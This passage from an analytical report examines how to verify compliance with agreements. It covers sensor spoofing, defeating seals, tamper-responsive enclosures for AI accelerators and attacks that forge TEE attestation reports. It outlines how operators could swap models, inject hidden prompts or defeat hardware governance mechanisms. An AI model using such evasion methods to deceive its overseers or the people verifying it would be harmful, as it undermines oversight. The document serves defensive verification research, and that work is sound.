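C2PA has since become stricter about whom it trusts. At the start of 2026 it closed its interim list of trusted certificates to new entries. For their certificates to count under the permanent list, makers must put their products through a conformance programme, which grades how well each product protects its keys and software. Google's Pixel 10 phones got the highest grade when they came out in 2025. They use a new key for every photograph, so nobody can link one person's pictures through the certificates.

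### Genuine readings that mislead

Even a camera without Nikon's fault will produce a valid signature for a careful photograph of an invented scene displayed on a good monitor, because the camera has correctly recorded the light that entered its lens. The signature proves only what the device reported, and Simmons had assumed that the report matched reality.

Moving the sensor works too. Suppose a factory must report the acidity of the water it discharges into a river, and a worker lifts the probe out of the pipe and hangs it in a bucket of clean water. The reading and the time are still correct, and the GPS position has changed by only a metre or two, but the water in the bucket isn't the factory's discharge. Some Chinese cities interfered with their air-quality sensors so that they, too, measured something other than what they were supposed to.

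In the Volkswagen case the instruments were accurate and in the right place. The company sold nearly half a million diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2015, with software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Signing the laboratory readings would have strengthened the evidence that the cars complied, even though they exceeded the limit on the road.

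### Four remedies and how to get past them

To deal with the bucket, the verifier can choose where the probe goes, fix it there and protect it with seals. Sandia's borehole was a placement of this kind, and in Crawford and Chadwick's organisation, representatives of many states helped build the monitoring sites. Controlled placement stops the prover from moving the sensor, but not from moving the activity. Gas can leave through another duct. If a state sets off a bomb in a cavity, the seismometer stays in place and correctly records a small tremor.

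A small tremor is also hard to interpret. Quarry and mining blasts can be as strong as a muffled nuclear test. One theory held that explosions would stand out from earthquakes at high frequencies, but when Sandia National Laboratories compared an explosion at the Nevada test site with a nearby earthquake, the explosion's signal faded faster, the opposite of what the theory predicted. Radioactive particles in the air can help identify a nuclear test when seismic data are ambiguous, which is a good reason to use independent kinds of sensor.

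If a prover has a 10% chance of fooling any one sensor, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, it has a 0.1% chance of fooling three. But if there is a 5% chance that a single trick will fool every sensor of the same kind, the prover's chance of success never falls below 5%, however many of those sensors the verifier adds. The same trick is less likely to fool sensors that work on different physical principles.

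Stubbs and Drell (2013), in *Public Domain Treaty Compliance Verification in the Digital Age*, would extend this to sensors that the public owns, such as phones and home instruments. They argue that false sensors would show up as outliers as long as most sensors in the network were genuine, and that a state flooding the network with false sensors would be easy to notice. That seems right, but a verifier who notices a flood learns only that the evidence is unreliable, which may be all the prover wanted. Extra instruments also would not have caught Volkswagen in the laboratory, where they would all have measured low emissions.

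The verifier can also make a random change in the sensor's surroundings and look for it in the signed data. For a camera, a lamp in the room could be on or off in each of 20 successive seconds, in a pattern the verifier picks on the spot. Old footage playing on a screen in front of the lens would match the pattern about once in a million attempts. A live imitation is harder to exclude, because the prover can watch the lamp and brighten the false scene in step with it. The lamp must also light the scene being monitored. Sandia's satellite light sensors contain a small lamp that ground controllers can switch on to test the electronics, but a sensor on the ground could pass that test with a cap over its lens.

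Surprise calibration is the best way to detect a biased instrument. An inspector who arrived without warning at the Berkshire plant with a bottle of reference gas could have found the false setting in minutes. If staff bias a monitor on 30% of days, ten visits on random days have a 97% chance of catching them. The chance drops to almost zero if staff can restore the correct setting while the inspector walks from the gate. Calibrating by remote command can be worse, because the command gives a station with corrupted software advance notice of the test.

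Volkswagen's software depended on the same kind of warning, and engineers from West Virginia University exposed the cheating by testing cars without it. In a study published in 2014, they put portable analysers in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although it had passed in a California laboratory. Since September 2017 the European Union has required road tests for new models. A manufacturer could still try to make a car recognise the bulky analyser attached to its exhaust. Roadside instruments measure the exhaust of passing cars without touching them, so the car would have no attached analyser to detect.

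## Seals and enclosures that reveal tampering

A verifier who installs a probe in a factory's discharge pipe has to leave it there until the next visit. The oldest way to detect tampering in the meantime is to put a seal on the probe. A seal only has to record that someone got in, so a twist of wire can be a better seal than a thick steel bolt. In *Research on Improving Cargo Security*, 2006 slides on years of seal testing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Johnston calls the term "tamper-proof seal" silly because a seal that cannot show tampering is useless.

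Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a container stays shut for six months. The inspector closes a numbered seal through the hasp and records the number, place, time and any marks that distinguish this seal from others of its type. Six months later, somebody examines the seal and compares it with the record. An intact seal is good evidence only if the whole routine worked. If the inspector recorded only the number, nobody can use the record to tell the original seal from a decent copy. A seal on the door also doesn't show whether someone got in through the walls, and Johnston warns that people can get through the walls of cargo containers and repair them surprisingly well.

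In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (1996), Johnston and Garcia also include in the routine how the user buys and stores seals, trains the people who handle them, and disposes of used seals. They thought most seals would benefit significantly from changes to these procedures.

### 244 designs and a stopwatch

The Los Alamos team counted a seal as defeated if someone could get at what it protected without leaving evidence that the usual inspection for that seal would detect, so tearing the seal off did not count. By 2006 the team had tested 244 designs and defeated them quickly and cheaply.

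| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent at the container | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of each further attack | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

More than half of the designs were in use for critical purposes, and about 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards. The most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but higher prices and more advanced technology added almost no protection. In a linear fit to 393 attacks, each extra dollar in price added about a quarter of a second to the time an attack needed. The correlation was 0.10, so price accounted for about 1% of the variation in attack time.

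These times somewhat overstate how easily an intruder could defeat a seal. In the 1996 tests, they were for one well-practised person and excluded the time spent practising. They also depended on how people actually inspected the seals, so careless inspection made a seal look worse than its hardware. Johnston and Garcia believed that detection would improve dramatically for many seals if security staff knew the most likely attacks and looked for them. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco noted in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002) that simple changes to a seal or its use could often make it much more effective, but that users almost never made them.

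### Storing the good news

The testers wanted inspectors to train with examples of attacked seals. They also proposed a different kind of seal. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of a break-in until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the evidence or replace the seal. In *Nuclear safeguards and security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) suggested that a seal instead store a secret, which they called "anti-evidence", to show that nobody has opened it yet, and erase the secret at the first intrusion.

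Their prototype, the Time Trap, used less than $8 of parts. It could produce a different code for every minute, and only the verifier had a copy of the codes. When the seal detected an opening, it displayed the time and the code for that minute, then erased the information it needed to produce later codes. An inspector who opens the container at 10:05 expects to see 10:05 and the right code. If someone already opened it in March, the display shows a time in March. A counterfeit seal cannot show the correct code for today. An inspector who doesn't know the codes can report the display to headquarters, which also proves that the inspector did the check.

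The slides' claim that this leaves an adversary nothing to hide, erase or counterfeit is true only if the sensor detects the entry and the seal erases the secret before the intruder can read it.

Seals are harder to rely on under a treaty, because inspectors may have to watch while the prover's staff attach them. A company guarding its own warehouse controls the building and chooses who attaches the seals. Johnston and colleagues pointed out that few seals are designed to guard against a dishonest installer. One remedy is a "choose or keep" rule, in which the prover offers two seals and the inspector picks one for the container and takes the other away for examination. If the prover doctors one seal in each pair, there is an even chance each time that the doctored seal goes to the laboratory. Provided the laboratory can recognise a doctored seal, the prover's chance of getting through ten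 rounds undetected is below one in a thousand.

The IAEA's own seals have since come somewhat closer to what the testers wanted. For decades, its most common seal was a small metal cap that closed over the ends of a wire. Inspectors cut it off and sent it to Vienna, where staff compared its internal marks with a record. The agency now also uses an electronic seal that sends light through a loop of optical fibre and keeps an authenticated log of every opening and closing. In the 2020s it began replacing the metal cap with an unpowered seal that inspectors can verify on the spot. With the newer seals, inspectors get an answer sooner and have more to compare than a number. The agency has its equipment tested for weaknesses but does not publish the details, so outsiders can't tell how well the new seals would resist attacks by the Los Alamos team.

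### Enclosures that erase their keys

Banks keep their most valuable cryptographic keys in *hardware security modules*, boxes that use a key without ever releasing it. The best of these apply the anti-evidence idea to a whole circuit board:

1. The maker wraps the board in a thin sheet of fine conductive tracks that wind back and forth, so that a tool can hardly pass through without breaking a track or joining two together.
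2. A circuit inside continuously measures the tracks' resistance or capacitance. Other sensors watch for extreme temperatures, radiation, laser light and abnormal voltages, which could disturb the electronics or stop the memory from erasing properly.
3. If a reading leaves its normal range, the circuit erases the master key.
4. The device has encrypted its other secrets with the master key, so erasing a few dozen bytes makes them all unreadable. The signing key is among them, and the device can no longer sign anything.

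IBM and the materials company Gore built a package of this kind for a cryptographic coprocessor, according to the trade site CircuitNet. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend several sensors that can each trigger the erasure, so that an attacker cannot prevent it by disabling one. They also recommend that each device send a frequent "all OK" message, which Johnston and colleagues had proposed for nuclear transport. A missing message raises an alarm, so an intruder cannot avoid detection by blocking the device's signals.

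The US government's standard for cryptographic devices, FIPS 140, has four levels. In outline, the physical requirements are:

| Level | What the device must have |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | Erasure of keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Erasure when someone penetrates the enclosure from any side, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

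NVIDIA's H100 accelerator has a Level 2 validation, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices at Level 4 in April 2025, all from IBM and Private Machines. One is a complete server, so the method can protect more than a small card. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes it as the first cloud-ready server to reach that level under the older version of the standard. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of these devices, but in 2001 researchers in Cambridge extracted keys from an older IBM coprocessor by exploiting its command software, without opening the enclosure.

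A buyer also has to check what the certificate covers. *Physical security of the nShield Connect*, from the security company Entrust, explains that the certified Level 3 boundary in that line of modules surrounds an internal module rather than the whole box. The outer box has its own tamper response, but the owner can switch it off. That is reasonable for a bank guarding against thieves but would make no sense in a treaty, where the owner is the party under suspicion. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes a small module coated in hard resin that would show tampering if it were visible. Because the module sits inside a sealed case, the resin resists tampering but gives the user no evidence of it.

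### Flat batteries, false alarms and repairs

The sensing circuit needs a battery so that it keeps running when the device is unplugged. Otherwise, an intruder could wait for a power cut. When the battery runs down, a cautious design erases the keys, so the result looks the same as a break-in. Faulty sensors and rough handling can also trigger erasure.

Suppose an agreement covers 100,000 enclosures and one in a thousand triggers falsely each year. The verifier would receive about two false alarms a week, and only 0.1% of the fleet would need replacing each year. A more serious problem is that a cheating prover can open a few enclosures and blame their batteries. As with Part 75's missing readings, the agreement needs a rule for these cases. It could require the prover to hand over every enclosure that has triggered, and count any that disappears as a breach.

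Makers reduce false alarms by keeping the parts that fail often outside the protected boundary. Staff can replace the fans or a power supply on the nShield Connect without setting off its tamper response, and vibration does not set it off either. If something does trigger it, the device stops its cryptographic work, alerts the operator and eventually forces a reset to factory settings. For a treaty, a reset would need a witness, because otherwise the prover could open the device, alter it, reset it and put it back into service as if new. The verifier would have to inspect the repaired device, watch it generate a new signing key and certify that key.

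### Boundaries that hold their own key

Some enclosures need no battery because their structure serves as the key. The idea goes back to *Physical One-Way Functions* (2002), in which Ravikanth Pappu and colleagues at MIT described a small block of clear resin containing hundreds of tiny glass spheres. A laser shone through the block produces a speckled pattern that depends on the position of every sphere, and a slight change in the laser's angle produces a completely different pattern. The spheres settle at random as the resin hardens, so even the maker cannot produce a second block with the same patterns. A verifier can record the patterns for many angles, hand the block over, and later identify it by requesting the patterns for a few of those angles.

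Engineers now call such an object a *physically unclonable function*, or PUF. Chips have them too. When a memory chip powers up, each cell tends to settle at 0 or 1 because of tiny manufacturing differences, and the resulting pattern can identify the chip or serve as a secret key. The pattern varies slightly between readings, so the chip stores correction data that restores the original bits without revealing the key.

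A mesh around a circuit board can work in the same way. The device measures small differences in capacitance between the tracks, corrects the errors and derives a key that decrypts its software, so it doesn't need to store the key while the power is off. If someone drills through the mesh, the capacitances change and the device can no longer derive the key. In 2019 Vincent Immler and colleagues reported on 115 covers of this type made with ordinary flexible-circuit technology, which they hoped would give protection comparable to FIPS Level 3.

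The error correction must tolerate heat and ageing but not drilling. Suppose the fingerprint has 1,000 bits and normal wear flips up to 50 of them, so the designer allows for 80 errors. A hole that flips 20 more bits would leave the key usable. The mesh must therefore be fine enough that even the smallest hole an attacker could use disturbs many measurements.

Petrie and Aarne describe other limits. Deriving a key can take seconds, so defending a running device against a fast attack also requires active sensing, which reacts within milliseconds. While the device is using the key, an attacker with good equipment might read it from the wires and registers it passes through. Encrypting a chip's software is a weak way to make the chip useless once opened, because one leaked copy of that software would unlock every chip of the same type.

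Radio could monitor a larger space. A transmitter inside the enclosure sends out waves, and a receiver measures their reflections, which change when an object intrudes. Petrie and Aarne note that the published tests used only metal probes. *Anti-Tamper Radio* assumed that no attacker could predict the effect of an intrusion, but *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) argues that a determined attacker might practise on a copy or simulation of the enclosure. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor object that recent papers proposing new measurements to detect tampering rarely discuss implementation errors or the security of the whole system.

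### Boxing in an AI accelerator

A sheet of tracks suits a bank's coprocessor, which gives off little heat. AI accelerators can give off 1,200 watts each, and their owners run tens of thousands of them. The main proposal for enclosing them is *flexHEG*, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that would hold the accelerator, its memory and a second processor that checks what the accelerator does. Tampering would wipe the secrets on both chips and could permanently disable the accelerator.

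The enclosure must let the chip's heat out. Petrie and Aarne consider putting the protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the cooling plate goes inside the enclosure, coolant pipes can pass through the wall, or a sealed inner loop can transfer heat to an outer one. Air cooling needs vents, and Entrust already puts baffles behind the vents of its hardware security modules to stop anyone from inserting objects, according to its *Physical security of the HSM*. Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam.

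Repairs may be harder to accommodate than cooling. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. An enclosure around one accelerator can be taken out of service when something fails. An enclosure around a rack of 72 is easier to design because it need not fit the details of each chip. But if each accelerator had a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance that all 72 survived would be about 2.5%. The rack could stay shut if it carried spares. Spares would be simpler to use in NVIDIA's racks, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than with Google's chips, which pass data around a grid and have trouble routing past a failed neighbour. An attacker who broke into a large enclosure would also gain access to many accelerators at once.

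Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that owners would accept an added cost of 1% to 2% in normal conditions, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with strong political backing. These figures are targets for the whole system, and no one has achieved them. They also estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years of work and produce something usable within one to three years. They wanted the full system ready for large-scale use by 2027. In April 2026 Ansari still classed it as needing research and development.

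There is some experimental work on parts of the design. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, reported tests in which small explosive charges built into a GPU's heatsink or support destroyed the hardware. This shows that an enclosure can disable its contents, but few operators will want explosives in a data centre when false alarms are possible. Jonathan Happel's company TamperSec is developing enclosures with sensor layers and conductive tracks. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that the product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips and stops people from disabling governance mechanisms on them. The Los Alamos results are a good reason to insist on an attack by an independent team rather than rely on an advertisement.

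The enclosure could also be the whole building. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access, along with verifiable control of who enters. The traffic-hashing scheme of Cankaya and colleagues needs some such arrangement, because it assumes that data leaves the site only through the monitored gateway and relies on others for the physical monitoring. Ordinary data-centre security will not provide this. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks, entry vestibules that admit one person at a time, and accelerators that protect a model even under physical attack. These measures help an owner keep outsiders, including treaty verifiers, away from valuable models.

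### Is evidence enough?

Ansari bases the case for tamper evidence on a comparison with the IAEA. The agency cannot switch off a reactor or physically prevent a government from cutting a seal. It works because a government that diverts material runs a high risk of leaving traces. A treaty might start if it requires only that opening a chip leave visible damage, but it may never start if it has to wait for chips that no state can open.

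The argument is persuasive where cheating requires opening many devices. Suppose a state must open 1,000 of its 100,000 enclosed accelerators to run a forbidden project. Inspectors who examine 300 at random, and can recognise any that have been opened, have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even if they overlook half of the opened ones in their sample, the chance is 78%. But someone who wants to steal a trained AI model may need to open only one accelerator, and the same inspection would have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

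Evidence can stop a breach only if the wait for an inspection plus the time needed to respond is shorter than the breach. The IAEA therefore aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, but allows a year for material that needs much more processing before use in a weapon. If a forbidden AI training run takes 120 days and the other parties need 60 to agree on a response, inspections have to be less than 60 days apart. An "all OK" message could cut the wait for evidence to minutes, but the other parties would still need 60 days to decide.

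A thief can copy a stolen model within hours, and a later inspection cannot undo the theft. An enclosure that protects a model therefore has to erase its keys before a thief reaches them. Evidence of a theft may still deter later ones, but not if the stolen model makes the thief too powerful to punish.

A state may also break the agreement openly, by expelling the inspectors and cutting into its accelerators. Petrie and Aarne accept that tamper evidence is useless in this case, because everyone already knows about the violation. They would have the enclosure disable the accelerator instead. But they think that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists protection against attackers with a state's resources as an open problem. Petrie and Aarne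 would therefore build the tamper-evident version first, and they expect companies to pay for stronger enclosures anyway to protect their models from theft.

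## Processors that attest to the software they run

An intact enclosure shows that nobody has opened a machine, but not which program it is running. Many server processors can now report this. They contain a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a separation of roles in which a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

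The main versions for servers, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the server's other software never receives. An administrator can shut the virtual machine down but is not supposed to be able to read or alter its contents. The industry calls this *confidential computing*.

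A remote customer cannot see whether these protections are in place, so the operator could run an ordinary virtual machine and claim it was protected. Remote attestation is meant to let the customer check.

### From the factory to the signed report

Suppose a customer rents a protected virtual machine and wants to know that it runs the promised program. The check uses the hashes, signatures and certificates described earlier. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, sets out its usual form, which in outline is:

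1. At the factory, the chip's maker gives each processor a unique secret. The processor derives a signing key from it, and the maker certifies the matching public key.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. Engineers call this *measured boot* and the result a measurement.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the version of its own security firmware and the random number.
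5. The customer follows the certificates up to the maker's root certificate and checks that the maker has not revoked any of them.
6. The customer compares the measurement with the hash of the software that the operator promised to run.

When software loads in stages, the measurement is a running hash. A register starts at zero, and each new component with hash h changes its value from R to H(R, h). If the firmware, operating system and program have hashes f, s and p, loading them in that order leaves the register at H(H(H(0, f), s), p). Software can add to the register but cannot set it directly, and each component's hash is added before the component runs. A doctored operating system therefore cannot keep its own hash out of the register, and it cannot feasibly find further additions that restore the expected value.

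The comparison in step 6 is useful only if the customer knows what the expected software does. Ideally the operator offers a *reproducible build*, which means it publishes source code that anyone can compile with the same tools to get an identical program with the same hash. The big cloud companies do not offer this for all the software involved. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, Google publishes the firmware that starts its protected virtual machines but not the source code. Microsoft has published source code for a similar layer, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running version came from it. In either case the customer has to trust the company's description of what the software does.

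### A GPU that depends on the processor beside it

AI models do most of their computing on accelerators, so these need protection as well as the main processor (CPU). NVIDIA has built a confidential mode into its data-centre GPUs since the H100. NVIDIA publishes only outlines of how this mode works, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together the details from patents, open-source drivers and experiments.

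The GPU's confidential mode depends on the CPU's TEE, where the customer's virtual machine runs the driver that sets up the GPU. The model and prompts also pass through this virtual machine to reach the GPU. The driver and the GPU establish secret keys to protect data on the link between the two chips, which the operator could tap. Gu and colleagues found that some control information still crossed the link unencrypted, and reported this to NVIDIA.

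The GPU also has its own identity key and signs its own report. A program inside the virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates, replaces the root certificate with its own copy of NVIDIA's in case the driver supplied a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then requests the report, which holds 64 measurement records. Another NVIDIA service supplies the expected values for that version of the driver and firmware. If everything matches, the user can put the GPU into service.

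In the arrangement Intel documents, an Intel service checks the CPU's report and an NVIDIA service checks the GPU's. The GPU check depends on the CPU check, because the customer learns about the GPU through software on the CPU. If the CPU's report is forged, that software could be passing on a genuine report from a GPU in another building. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* counts this dependence as a gap in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100. It points to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator protects its own memory and does not need to trust the CPU.

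Protection slows the GPUs down somewhat. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai and so have an interest in the results, but they ran the same workloads on the same eight-GPU server with protection on and off. Protection reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight when a large language model was answering requests, though the loss was 30% to 40% with poorly configured software. It reduced training throughput by 10% to 13%, because GPUs in training constantly exchange data that they now have to encrypt.

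Judging by the added costs that Petrie and Aarne expect owners to accept, companies might protect their chat services with little persuasion, but protecting training would take a determined government. The benchmark also left out traffic between servers, which is heavy in a large training run.

### Which model answered?

Suppose a hospital pays for answers from version 4.1 of a medical model, which an outside auditor has tested. The operator could save money by quietly using a smaller model. It could sign a log of every answer, but its own software writes the log. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a record to a logbook that an aircraft's crew fill in themselves, and proposes tying it to the equivalent of a flight recorder that somebody else has sealed. Extended to a GPU, the scheme could work like this:

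1. The auditor publishes the hash of version 4.1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the hash of an approved server program.
2. The processor measures the server program as it starts. The program checks the GPU's report, then hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the measurement.
3. The hospital sends its question and a fresh random number.
4. The program runs the model, then asks the processor for a report that includes a hash of the question, the answer and the random number.
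5. The hospital checks the signature and certificates, compares the measurements with the auditor's hashes, and recomputes the last hash from the answer it received.

A smaller model would produce a different measurement. Sokolov tried a simple version on one computer, with an emulated security chip and a stand-in for the model file. The check accepted the honest report and flagged a changed model. It also rejected an old report sent in reply to a new challenge and a genuine report attached to a different answer. The test shows that the protocol is logically sound, but not that a real chip would resist attack, because the chip was emulated.

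The approved program must limit what the operator can do. If the operator can insert hidden instructions ahead of the question, version 4.1 will follow them and the report will still be valid, so the hash must cover the whole input. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so running the same question ten times can produce different answers. A program that let the operator do this and send the most convenient answer would pass every check above.

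Even with a strict program, the hospital still has to trust:

- Intel or AMD, as well as NVIDIA, to have built the chips as described and kept the signing secrets safe
- the firmware in both chips to have no flaw that the operator can exploit
- the services that supply revocation lists and expected measurements, and any service that does the checking on the hospital's behalf
- the auditor to have tested the model whose hash it published
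- the server program to have no serious bugs, and the tools that compiled it to be honest
- the connection to end at the machine that produced the report
- everyone who can get physically close to the server
- the hospital's own computer, which performs the check

The Ritual engineer thinks that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of every processor they sell, and that a government could therefore order them to hand some over. The engineer concedes that this is speculative. The evidence of problems with the firmware, the connection and physical access is much stronger.

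### Four findings since 2025

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026), first announced in October 2025, showed that a hobbyist with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could obtain the keys behind Intel's attestation reports, and then pass off unprotected CPU and GPU workloads as protected ones. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) showed that after one brief physical visit with $159 of parts, an operator who controls the server's software can forge these reports on Intel machines.

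In November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published Mior, an attack that lets a malicious virtual machine present the report of a harmless one. It requires only control of an AMD server's basic software and an ordinary add-in card such as a GPU, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues found in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) that an attacker who never touches the server can make a customer who is connected to one machine accept another machine's genuine report. The attack works with any of seven proposed methods for tying the report to the connection.

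The last result describes the easiest flaw to repair. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, replies in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of building a connection, not the hardware or attestation itself. That is a fair description of the flaw, but customers depend on the connections that companies have built. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp among those affected. Sakurai argues that to break the better designs, an attacker would first need a key that only a physical attack could extract. Sardar and colleagues disagree, because faulty software or poor random numbers could also expose the key.

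Sardar and colleagues advise developers to request the report only after the connection is established, and at least one affected company now does this. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another fix, a tool that attests the current session's key and withholds sensitive data until the check succeeds. Neither approach helps if the machine at the other end can forge its report.

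### When the owner is the suspect

The chip makers fix flaws that an attacker can exploit through software. After an earlier flaw of this kind, AMD changed its firmware so that a virtual machine could confirm from the attestation report that the fix was active. AMD's design explicitly treats the server's start-up software as untrusted, so Mior was also a flaw by AMD's own standard. AMD lists firmware dated 12 August 2026 to address Mior, and planned to give server makers the full update in December.

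Intel and AMD both told the TEE.fail researchers that physical attacks were out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a reply to another group's physical attack, likewise said that the company planned no mitigation because the attack was outside its published threat model. Intel also indicated that no software update could change the part of the processor responsible for the TEE.fail weakness, so existing machines will have it for as long as they run.

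Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to stop. The vendors' position makes more sense for an ordinary cloud customer. Google, Microsoft and Amazon guard their buildings, and a technician who tampered with a rack would risk prison for no obvious gain. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, has argued that its real purpose is to make it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to disclose customers' data. Glaze considers it a mistake to try to eliminate the need to trust the host altogether.

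Under an enforceable agreement, however, the machine's owner is the party that may be cheating. The owner controls the building, employs the technicians and can take as long as it likes, so it would also control the physical security that vendors rely on to protect the hardware. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in several blockchain systems, which had adopted trusted execution environments so that users would not need to trust operators.

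A stolen key also undermines Ansari's argument that physical attacks do not scale, because a key taken from one machine can sign false reports for many others. The verifier can limit this by registering every processor's unique identifier and expecting one stream of reports from each. It would then notice if a thousand machines used one identity, but false reports from the single compromised machine would still appear valid.

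### Better memory, guarded buildings and known operators

De Meulemeester and colleagues attribute their result to a lack of *freshness*, their term for a guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version. Today's server processors encrypt their memory but do not provide this guarantee. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers had stronger protection but covered far less memory, 512 megabytes compared with a terabyte on servers, according to Chuang and colleagues. Extending that protection to all of a server's memory without slowing the server badly is still a research problem. It would also require new chips, and Sakurai considers waiting for them unrealistic.

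The alternative is to keep attackers away from the machines, but an ordinary report doesn't show where a machine is. The Ritual engineer points out that a machine in a basement running Google's published firmware would produce a report that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre. Several schemes therefore add a second signature, from an organisation that vouches for the machine's location or owner.

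| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's cloud-provider key | AMD, for a registered cloud company | AMD processors |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Intel processors |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that issues its own certificates | Intel, AMD and Arm processors |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance whose members witness machines in person and vote | Depends on the registry |

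In Sakurai's scheme, TEE Anchor, the organisation signs a certificate for the processor's unique identifier. The verifier does the normal check, then confirms that the identifier in the report matches the one in the certificate. The extra step takes only about five milliseconds.

But Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines and leaves security to the organisation. A suspected cheat could sign certificates for all its own servers. For an agreement, the signer should therefore be the verifier or a joint inspectorate. An inspector could visit the site, record each processor's identifier, seal the server in a tamper-evident enclosure and only then issue the certificate. If a later visit found a broken seal, the inspectorate could revoke the certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. Proof of Cloud's witnesses are the nearest existing equivalent, but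 visiting every processor is slow. The Ritual engineer reports that the alliance has not yet deployed its planned continuous monitoring.

Blockchain networks reacted to TEE.fail mainly by restricting who could join. According to the same engineer, every network that published a response either already required more than a valid attestation report for admission or began to do so afterwards. Secret Network, for example, lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join automatically, but others must be on an approved list or be admitted by a vote. A treaty cannot use this approach, because it has to include the states that the others distrust.

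A verifier can run the same computation on machines belonging to rival parties and compare the results. As with independent sensors, each extra machine makes a false result less likely to get through, provided that one uncompromised machine is enough to reveal a discrepancy. However, a secret stored on all the machines becomes less safe, because it leaks if any one of them is compromised. With three machines that each have an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the probability of a leak is about 27%. Duplication therefore suits tests on material that nobody needs to hide, provided the program gives repeatable results.

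### Where attestation is good enough today

Attestation works best when the party making the promise has no physical access to the machine. In the hospital example, suppose the operator rents its servers from a large cloud company. To substitute a smaller model, the operator would need help from the cloud company's staff, and the cloud company would be risking its whole business to save a small customer some money. If the cloud company also vouches for the machines and the software is up to date, attestation is adequate for a commercial promise like this one.

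It is also reasonable for a business that wants to protect ordinary data from hackers, other tenants or a curious administrator. It is less suitable for a very valuable secret, since one successful insider could copy it.

A firm that owns its data centre needs closer supervision. Managers at the Berkshire plant had a technician bias the monitor, and a firm could just as easily have a technician tamper with a server, which takes a brief visit and $159 of parts. If the firm can forge attestation reports, attestation barely raises the chance of detection, so deterrence would have to come from sealed servers and surprise inspections.

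Attestation alone is not enough for an agreement between states about their own machines. Renting the machines from a private cloud company helps only if the suspected state has no power over the company. In 2023, for example, the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and can forbid the recipient to tell anyone. A state with that kind of authority over a data centre could plausibly get a technician inside.

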